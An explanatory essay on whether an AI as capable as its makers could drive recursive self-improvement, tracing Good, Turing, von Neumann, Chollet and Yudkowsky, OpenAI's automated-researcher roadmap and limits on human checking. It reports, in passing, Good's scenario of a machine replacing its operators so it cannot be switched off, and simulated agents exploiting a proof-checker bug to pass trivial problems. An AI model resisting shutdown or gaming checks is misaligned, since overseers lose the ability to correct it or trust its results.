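# Building an AI as capable as its makers: why it is a concern of its own

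## What is the concern, and where did it come from?

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), a system had one of its makers' skills. A chess program usually plays chess far better than the people who wrote it, but it cannot write a chess program, repair the computer it runs on or judge whether a new search method is worth a month's work. A system that could do every job in the laboratory that built it would have those skills too, and could therefore build AI systems itself.

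The concern is that once a laboratory has a system as capable as its own staff, it can set that system to work on a successor. If the successor is better at the work, it can build a better one still, and this cycle may come to run faster than people can follow or check. People would then depend on systems more capable than themselves, including at the skills needed to notice and correct a fault. A system with one narrow skill, such as a chess program, does not lead to this, however strong it gets. Researchers dispute nearly every step of this argument. Some doubt that one system will ever have such a range of skills, while others accept that it could but doubt that the gains would build on one another.

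A *narrow system* is an AI that performs well in one domain, such as a program that plays chess or one that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A *general system* performs well across most tasks people do with their minds, including unfamiliar ones, though researchers disagree about where that line falls. An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. The concern is about a general system that is also an agent. A system can be one without the other. A warehouse robot that plans its own route is an agent but narrow, while a chatbot that answers one question at a time may be quite general without being much of an agent.

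*AI research* means all the work of making AI systems: choosing directions, designing, coding, running and analysing experiments, and training. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. An *intelligence explosion* is the fast version, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of it happen in months or less.

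### What the makers do

The phrase "as capable as its makers" is vague without a list of what the makers do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, is a first attempt at such a list. It divides the research work of a frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable models, into more than sixty tasks in six phases. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs that economists use to track automation, but O\*NET's own entry for computer researchers was far too broad to be useful.

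| Phase | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing whether to scale up a new training recipe |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Turning an idea into a plan that an engineer can build |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for an experiment |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving the model to users | Catching a training run that is going wrong and restoring it |
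| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out why a change helped |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the main results |

Much of this work is unlike the popular picture of a scientist having an idea. The Run phase, for example, consists of monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the finished model available to users.

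The phases also depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same six phases to sort the work that the company's staff hand to coding agents, and it describes how a single improvement reaches a model. Researchers design the change, write tests to judge its effect, write the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that work into a main training run. A failure at any of these points can hold up everything else. So a system that did five of the phases superbly and the sixth badly would help a laboratory greatly but would not be its equal, and the laboratory's staff would spend their time on the sixth. How much of the work AI systems already do has only recently been measured.

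Epoch AI built the list from existing literature and brainstorming, and invites corrections. It also concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. For example, they might not need to write memos if they had other ways to pass results to one another. Matching the makers at all sixty-odd tasks may therefore be more than the loop requires.

### The idea before it had a mechanism

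The fear that machines will displace people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins a timeline of such ideas with the writer Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and called for the destruction of every machine. In Butler's account, the machines get better because their owners keep adding to them.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, came closer to the concern. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), given on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. In Muehlhauser's reading of the lecture, computers would improve by learning from experience, as a pupil does. This route does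 not yet involve machines designing machines.

Irving John Good supplied the idea that a good enough machine could design a better one. He was a statistician who had worked under Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, when the two had talked about intelligent machines. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, his report for IBM (Good, 1959), predicted that once a machine began this work, an "explosion" would occur and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology. Whether the result was utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings."

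Three years later, Good (1962) sketched a method in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good also had two reservations that later accounts tend to omit. There might be a ceiling to machine intelligence, though he thought the odds were against it. And a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead.

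### Good's argument

The most widely quoted version is the following passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a paper that many authors date to 1966.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
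4. An "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, on one condition: it must be docile enough to explain how they can keep it under control.

The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow mostly from the definition. The fourth moves from what a machine *could* design to a claim about what *would* happen, without addressing whether each new design would be much better than the last.

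Good's machine is also far more capable than its makers, whereas the concern begins with one that merely equals them. Good thought the gap between the two was small. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied, in a passage Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. The doubling is a guess, based on the idea that a machine, unlike a brain, can be made bigger by spending more.

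The condition in the fifth step makes the machine the source of the method for controlling it, which only helps if people already have grounds to trust what the machine tells them. Good seems to have recognized this problem. Muehlhauser records that by 1970 Good was arguing that a power switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots so that nobody could turn it off. Good thought people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

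Good still supported building the machine. The paper opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat notes that most quotations leave out both this sentence and the condition about docility. He reads the opening as a product of the Cold War, when the world's problems seemed to need better thinking than people could supply. In a short biographical note for a 1998 award ceremony, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

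### Later versions

In September 1966, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI as a field, named two things a program would need before the loop could start: at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process, and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Programs at the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once that changed, Minsky wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin, and he left open whether people could keep control of it. A program that writes a thousand variants of itself but cannot tell which is best has not improved anything, so the Analyse phase matters as much as the Build phase.

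The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity, and drew a harsher conclusion from it. In *Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) credits Good with the essence of the runaway but complains that he did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought a machine of the kind Good described would not be a tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The analogy has an obvious weak point, since chimpanzees did not design people or choose what people would want, but it makes clear how this concern differs from worries about ordinary machinery.

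The forecasts that came with these arguments have a poor record so far. Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and by his 1965 paper thought it more likely than not that one would arrive before the end of the century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. The misses are a reason to distrust the forecasters' sense of timing, but they matter less for the arguments themselves, which do not depend on a date.

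Academics mostly ignored all this. The philosopher David Chalmers thought that was a shame and tried to state the argument in a form that people could properly criticize. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) breaks it into three claims: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human, which Chalmers calls AI+; and soon after that, there will be AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first claim and decades for each of the others.

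The third claim rests on Good's reasoning, with the addition of a step he left out. An AI+ is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the AI+, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same goes for its successor. If each machine creates the more intelligent successor it is capable of designing, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

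Chalmers qualifies all three claims with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision, by people or by the machines, that continuing is a bad idea. This qualification closes much of the gap between "could" and "would" in Good's fourth step. It leaves open how large each gain would be, and gains can continue forever without adding up to much, as the sequence 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on never reaches 2. Chalmers also assumes, for the sake of argument, that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Both assumptions remain in dispute.

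Chalmers's quotation of Good stops just before the condition about docility, although the paper later returns to the subject by asking how people could improve the chances of a good outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that question the centre of a book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a much wider public. Bostrom argued that even if the machines were decades away, keeping them safe looked hard enough that the work should start at once.

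### A date on a company's calendar

In October 2025, OpenAI made the idea a target. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that it was plausible the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, who presented the research roadmap, described the second system as fully autonomous and able to run its own research projects, according to The Decoder. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that OpenAI preferred this goal to a definition of artificial general intelligence that would satisfy everyone; a company can at least check whether it has built an automated researcher.

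On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now words the 2028 goal a little differently from Pachocki's version, as an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" on both the capabilities and the safety of AI. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions.

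The intern and the researcher therefore differ mostly in the first of the six phases. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's coding agents produced in August 2026, and people at the company still set its research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It reported "strong progress" towards the researcher and kept March 2028 as the date for it.

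## Can a maker build its own equal, or its better?

Good's argument only works if a maker can produce something more capable than itself. An old doubt about this is that a machine contains only what somebody put into it, so it seems that it must always be less capable than its maker. If that were right, people could never build a system equal to themselves, and a system that somehow reached their level could only build inferior successors.

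### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In computing, the doubt goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine and wrote that it could not come up with ideas of its own: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She thought the engine could still give its users new answers, but only by methods they already had. For example, she wrote that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to go through.

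Turing (1950) gave several replies to Lovelace's objection. One, which he took from the physicist Douglas Hartree, was that she had seen no evidence of a machine that could think for itself but had not shown that such a machine was impossible. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

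Turing also said that machines surprised him all the time, because he set them up without working out everything that would follow. He suspected that people who think machines cannot surprise anyone assume that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. But surprising someone is a low standard, since even a pair of dice can do it, and Turing did not expect his reply to silence his critics.

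Turing's most suggestive reply compared the mind to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are like the small pile and give back less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce whole theories. He asked whether a machine could be like those few. He had no proof that it could, and called such comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief".

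### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann put the question more exactly in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He began with two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it must hold a full description of each product and instructions for assembling it. On that view, machines that build machines should get simpler with every generation. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and through evolution they have produced far more complicated ones. By "complication" von Neumann meant, roughly, an object's ability to do difficult and involved things.

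He resolved the conflict with a design on paper. An automaton, or self-operating machine, floats in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as girders, switches, muscles that contract, and devices that weld or cut. It has three units:

- a *constructor*, which reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes;
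- a *copier*, which turns one description into two;
- a *controller*, which switches the other two on and off in the right order.

Suppose somebody gives the automaton a description of a machine X. It then goes through three steps.

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes two copies of the description.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which builds X from one of the copies.
3. The controller attaches the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

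So far the automaton has made nothing more complicated than what it received. But X can be any machine, including the automaton itself. Given a description of its own constructor, copier and controller, the automaton builds a second automaton with a copy of that description attached, and the second can do the same. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann specified these units to work for every X before he chose the automaton as X. The automaton follows the description as instructions and also copies it without needing to interpret it, so the description does not have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

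With one more change, the offspring can exceed the parent. If the description covers the automaton plus an extra device D, the offspring will have D, which the parent lacked, and will pass it on.

Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical size can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can build their equals or something more complicated. He guessed that this size was in the millions of parts. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) formalizes this idea. It assigns each system a "generation rank" and proves that the rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases and that a threshold exists.

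The construction refutes the general principle that a maker must be more complicated than what it makes. It shows much less about intelligence, because the automaton does not invent D. Somebody has to write D into the description, or D has to arise by accident. In von Neumann's account, a random change to the part of the description that covers D produces a modified device, which later generations inherit, while a change to the three core units usually leaves the line sterile. But the automaton has no way to select a better D over a worse one, whereas in nature selection happens because some organisms survive and others die.

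Any computer can duplicate a program, so the self-copying that von Neumann worked hard to explain is trivial for software. To improve on itself, a machine must also think of a better design and recognise it as better, and it may be able to do neither even if it copies itself very well. Von Neumann wrote that above the critical size the building of automata by automata could become "explosive", which sounds much like Good's "intelligence explosion". But von Neumann admitted that he had no proper measure of complication, so his threshold should not be read as a level of intelligence above which machines start to improve themselves.

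### Building the learner instead of the skill

In practice, people build machines that outdo them by running a process that finds a skill. Turing proposed such a process in 1950. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate about sixty people working for fifty years might write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, if none of their work had to be thrown away. He suggested instead writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. Experimenters would try one child machine after another and keep the ones that learned best. This resembles natural selection, but Turing hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

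Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. This answers Lovelace better than the point that machines can surprise us, because people must know how to order the machine to learn but need not know the method it ends up with.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, is a clear example. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero had only the rules, and it improved by repeating a cycle:

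1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training then adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the moves the search chose, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.

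A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from in the next round. The network doesn't need a stronger player to teach it, because the search improves slightly on the network's own moves and the rules determine who won.

The program began with random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports that it then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion. After 40 days of training, the gap was wider. Colyer (2017), in a summary with the same title, gives the program's Elo rating as 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version. A 200-point lead in Elo means winning about three games in four, and a 1,446-point lead means losing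 about one in four thousand. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* adds that the program found advanced strategies that human players had missed over the thousands of years Go has been played. Its makers did not know those strategies, so they could not have written them into the program.

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to make Good's idea seem less far-fetched. The comparison is only partly right, because AlphaGo Zero got better at playing Go but no better at making Go programs. DeepMind's researchers had designed the network, the search and the learning rule. Training changed only the numbers inside the network, which the network could use only to assess positions on a Go board.

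The game also made the cycle unusually easy to run, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly with little computation and nobody can dispute the result of a finished game. A researcher with an idea for a better AI system usually has to test it with an expensive experiment, and may still argue with colleagues about what the result means. So AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that makers can build a system better than themselves at a particular skill, but only weak evidence that they could do the same for AI research.

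### Does it take a civilisation?

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural network library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself. Mind Matters (2018) quotes this claim with approval. Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, through countless people working over very long periods with books, mathematics, computers and the internet. In his view, most of what people call human intelligence is in those shared tools rather than in anyone's head. He argued that a future AI, like a person, could contribute to the shared effort but could not design an intelligence greater than itself.

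Chollet supported this with cases in which a good brain was not enough. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. And people with exceptionally high IQs, he argued, do not solve major outstanding problems or gain exceptional control over their surroundings. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the last point by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. That is a fair reply to the claim about achievement, but it does not count against Chollet's view of culture, because all three men had a scientific education and much earlier work to build on.

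Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about recursive self-improvement since the 1990s, answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the results of the enormous effort people had put into Go over many generations. Anyone who thinks a single system cannot outdo civilisation at building AI therefore has to explain how that task differs from Go.

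A plausible explanation is that the rules of Go contain everything there is to know about the game, so a program can rediscover all of it by playing. But nobody can work out from a set of rules which AI designs will succeed; people have to test them on real computers with data from the world. This is a good reason to expect AI research to go more slowly than learning Go, but it does not show that only a civilisation can do that research.

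Chollet's premise is true so far, since no one person has designed a mind greater than their own. But his conclusion does not follow, because a system as capable as its makers would match a laboratory's whole staff, not one person. The system would also inherit mathematics and the computer chip, as the staff did, rather than having to invent them.

An AI system would not have to work alone, either. A company that has trained one system can run many copies at once, and the copies could divide up the work, keep shared records and check one another's results. Yudkowsky did not see why it mattered whether the designer was one agent or a hundred, as long as the whole behaved coherently. His earlier *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had already used "agency" to include well-coordinated groups of agents. Chollet's own theory supports this reply, because if intelligence belongs mostly to groups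 and their tools, a large group of AI systems with good tools is the sort of thing that might design a better system.

The weak point is the phrase "well-coordinated". Yudkowsky himself cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He blames their defeat on the slowness of human speech, and AI systems can exchange messages faster. But the game also suggests that the number of minds in a group is a poor guide to its ability.

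Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy overlooks a flaw in an experiment because of how it was trained, a thousand copies may overlook it too. Human scientists correct some of their errors because they have learned different things and enjoy proving one another wrong. A laboratory could get some of that variety by giving the copies different training or mixing in other models. Some errors would also show up in test results even if every copy had missed them. A group of copies could probably do work that a single copy could not, but it would be a mistake to count a million copies as a million researchers.

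Chollet also made an argument that applies whether or not the AI works alone. He wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that people and their tools have long been improving one another, so better brains would just join a process already under way. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. They would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. The 50 is a guess, but if brains made no difference, as Chollet's claim implies, the factor would be close to 1.

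## Why would such a system differ from a narrow tool?

Suppose that people can build a system as good as themselves at AI research. Machines have already outdone their makers at arithmetic, chess and Go without setting off an intelligence explosion, so a sceptic may ask why this skill should be different. The case for a difference in kind comes down to five claims about such a system:

1. Its abilities include making AI, so it can work on its own successors.
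2. It can replace people throughout a process, where a tool speeds up one step.
3. People can copy it, run it fast and run it without rest.
4. Nobody can list its uses and harms by domain in advance.
5. Its makers can no longer check it by being better at the work.

A chess program already fits some of these descriptions, so they cannot all mark the difference.

### Working on its own successors

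A system skilled at AI research could use each gain in skill to look for further gains, whereas AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go was no use for writing its next version.

Tools have helped people make better tools for a long time, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. That loop has never led to runaway progress, and people still do much of the work in each round. Chan and colleagues think AI would differ in the share of the work it contributes. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the work on the next one. This is a difference of degree, though perhaps a large one. A company can also put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost at once, while it has to wait years for a factory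 to make a better chip.

Generality and skill at AI research also don't always go together. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, point out that a company might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by some definition, and still be far from recursive self-improvement, or the other way round. The concern about building an AI as capable as its makers would still apply to a system that was superb at AI research but hopeless at law or nursing.

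Forecasters disagree about how much difference the skill would make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records, gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects, so they treated the ability as important but far from decisive.

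### One step or the whole process

A research project might have six phases that take a month each, one after another. A tool that makes one phase ten times faster cuts the project from six months to 5.1, and even a tool that made that phase instant could only cut it to five. If AI did five of the phases instantly, the project would still take a month, because people would have to do the sixth. That limit goes away only when AI can do the last phase too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes such a system, which handles the entire cycle from choosing research questions to testing and refining the result.

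In practice, a laboratory would move its staff to the work that AI could not do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this by dividing research into many tasks, some of which AI can perform. Call the share it can perform α. A second number, σ, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Even with unlimited computing power to run the AI, research output cannot rise above a ceiling. As a multiple of what the staff could do unaided, that ceiling is

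(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

With Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times the unaided output when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90% of them. If extra work on one task could not make up for another at all, σ would be zero and the ceiling at 90% would be only 10 times. These ceilings are not forecasts, because no company has unlimited computing power and the model leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. They suggest that AI could greatly increase a laboratory's output while people still did a tenth of the tasks. They also show why a tool for one step has so little effect, however good it gets.

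The interviews with AI researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest that creative work may be one of the tasks people keep longest. Many researchers thought AI lacked creativity. Two thought AI could produce plenty of ideas and that the harder problem was telling the good ones from the bad, which is close to what Minsky said in 1966.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a job may require permission as well as skill. Society will not let an AI system run large medical experiments on people, so the system cannot do everything a medical researcher does, however capable it becomes. Permission is less of an obstacle in AI research, because most of the work is digital and the company that would have to give permission is the one that wants to automate it. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most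 other work.

### Copies, speed and rest

Google DeepMind's researchers and their co-authors Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.)

| Advantage | What a computer allows | How people compare |
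|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds | A person needs hours for one book |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once, by adding computing power | Nobody can add computing power to a brain |
| Memory | Holding far more in mind, and memorizing large parts of the internet | A person can keep only a few things in mind at once |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a newer or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | A mind stays in its brain |
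| Exact copying | Duplicating a system along with everything it has learned; pausing and restoring it | A new researcher takes decades to raise and train |
| Sharing experience | Giving every copy the records of what one copy did, or even the changes that training made to it | People have to explain what they have learned |

All six advantages grow as computers improve. Digital systems also have disadvantages. Brains may use a form of computation that needs less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people had to develop deep, compact ideas about the world because they communicate so slowly, and that a machine with fast connections may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human ideas anyway, but say they do not know whether this is enough.

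Every row of the table also applies to a chess program, but a million copies of one playing a million games at once would have little effect on the world. Copying multiplies whatever skill a system has, so it matters most when that skill is scarce, as skill at AI research is.

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a program can run for all 8,760, or 4.38 times as many. So 100,000 copies working at human speed would supply the hours of about 438,000 people, and at ten times human speed they would do the work of more than four million. More hours of work would not necessarily produce proportionally more discoveries.

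Chan and colleagues estimate in three steps how many copies of such a system a company could run. They measure AI output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day.
2. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

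They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers each.

The estimate is of what the computers could support once AI systems reach the level of human experts, and it depends on several assumptions. The most important is that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. If they needed a hundred times as much for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. The company would also have to use all this capacity for research, leaving none for its customers. The token count comes from what models wrote during the runs, which may be less than a full day of expert research requires.

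The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which estimated about 7 million workers in 2025, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, which gives only about 100,000 brains. But these would run day and night, so by the arithmetic above they would supply the working hours of some 438,000 people. The frontier companies together have around 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. All the methods are crude, but each gives an AI workforce many times larger than the human one.

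A workforce of AI researchers could also grow much faster than a human one. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training and hiring those people took decades. A company could be running 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours if it took the computers away from other work.

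*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that AI need not break the mould because "we already have billions of humans". This is a good reply to the claim that a general mind is dangerous just because it is general. But nobody can turn those billions of people into AI researchers within a week, or have them all start with the same knowledge and goal.

A stronger doubt is whether so many researchers would be of much use. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery twice. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because somebody has to try each change and see what happens before choosing the next.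 Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, but still thinks a laboratory can use only so many at once.

Good organization helps. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had teams of AI agents speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. When the agents shared their results and had specialized roles, their programs took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently. The gains are useful but modest, and they come from narrow tasks with a clear score.

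Having more researchers may not make up for their lack of ability. Tadepalli notes that standard economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If that's right, 20 million copies of a mediocre researcher might achieve less than a few hundred excellent ones, and the workforce estimate matters only once the copies are good researchers.

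### Uses and harms that nobody can list

A chess program has few uses beyond winning games, teaching players and helping people cheat. A program that predicts protein shapes has more, but a biologist could probably list most of them.

Even a test of a general system itself can miss what it can do, because its abilities include those of any software it can find and use. Kapoor and Narayanan note that language models are mediocre at chess at best. But if asked to play, a model that can search the web and run code could download a chess engine and then play better than any human.

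Theory does not help much with the list of uses. Genewein and colleagues explain that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search through too many possible games. This limit matters little in practice, since programs already play superbly by using shortcuts. For a new problem, the only way to learn how well shortcuts work may be to find some and try them. Researchers can also extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. This has predicted test scores remarkably well in some cases and failed in others, and even an accurate prediction of a score does not show everything a model could be used for.

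The same is true of other technologies. In 1950 nobody could have listed everything that people would do with computers. Listing the uses of an agent is even harder because it chooses its own actions and may find uses that neither its makers nor its users had in mind.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest distinguishing a system's capability, which is what it can do when given a task, from its power, which is what it can change in the world. People decide how much power to give a system, so a company can stop it from spending money or contacting strangers without knowing everything it would do if allowed. That seems right for a system that books travel or helps with shopping, but it is harder to apply to one that does AI research, because the work requires access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its next model.

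### Checking the work

DeepMind's researchers did not have to be better at Go than AlphaGo Zero to check its results, because the rules determine who won. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. Being less capable than the machine is therefore a problem only where people have no independent way to test its work. They lack one for much of AI research, including judging whether a line of work deserves another year and whether a new model is safe to release.

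AI systems are taking less and less time to reach top marks on new tests. Once they are better than people, examiners can no longer compare their answers with human ones, and nobody has worked out how to test for *general* ability above the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem.

Automatic checks can also have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats. This suggests that AI systems could help people check other AI systems, if people gave them the authority to act and made sure they did not join in the cheating.

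Even if the system is no better than its makers, they would not have time to check all its work, though they could check any one piece, as colleagues do for each other. Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers and its AI systems do the work of 20 million. Each researcher would then have 4,000 days' worth of research to check every day, with about seven seconds for each day's worth. They could check a sample, as auditors do, but they might miss a rare and serious fault. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the research will have fewer chances to notice problems and may eventually lose the expertise to recognise them.

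### Is human level a special point?

Many researchers doubt that there is a line at which AI becomes different in kind. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum. They use a measure from two members of their group, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, that averages how well an agent does across every task a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. The median human is one point on that scale. They suggest that society may face a series of large changes rather than a single one when AI reaches that point.

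AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* looks for reasons to expect a sudden jump in progress, meaning an advance that would have taken many years at the earlier rate. It finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely with AGI than with technology in general, where such jumps are very rare, but it leaves the question open.

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which undeniably worked and affected the world immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They think AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity, computers and the internet did. This is a good argument about hospitals and schools, but it is weaker for an AI company, which can use its own system for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they could be wrong about self-improvement,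 and they want early warning systems for it.

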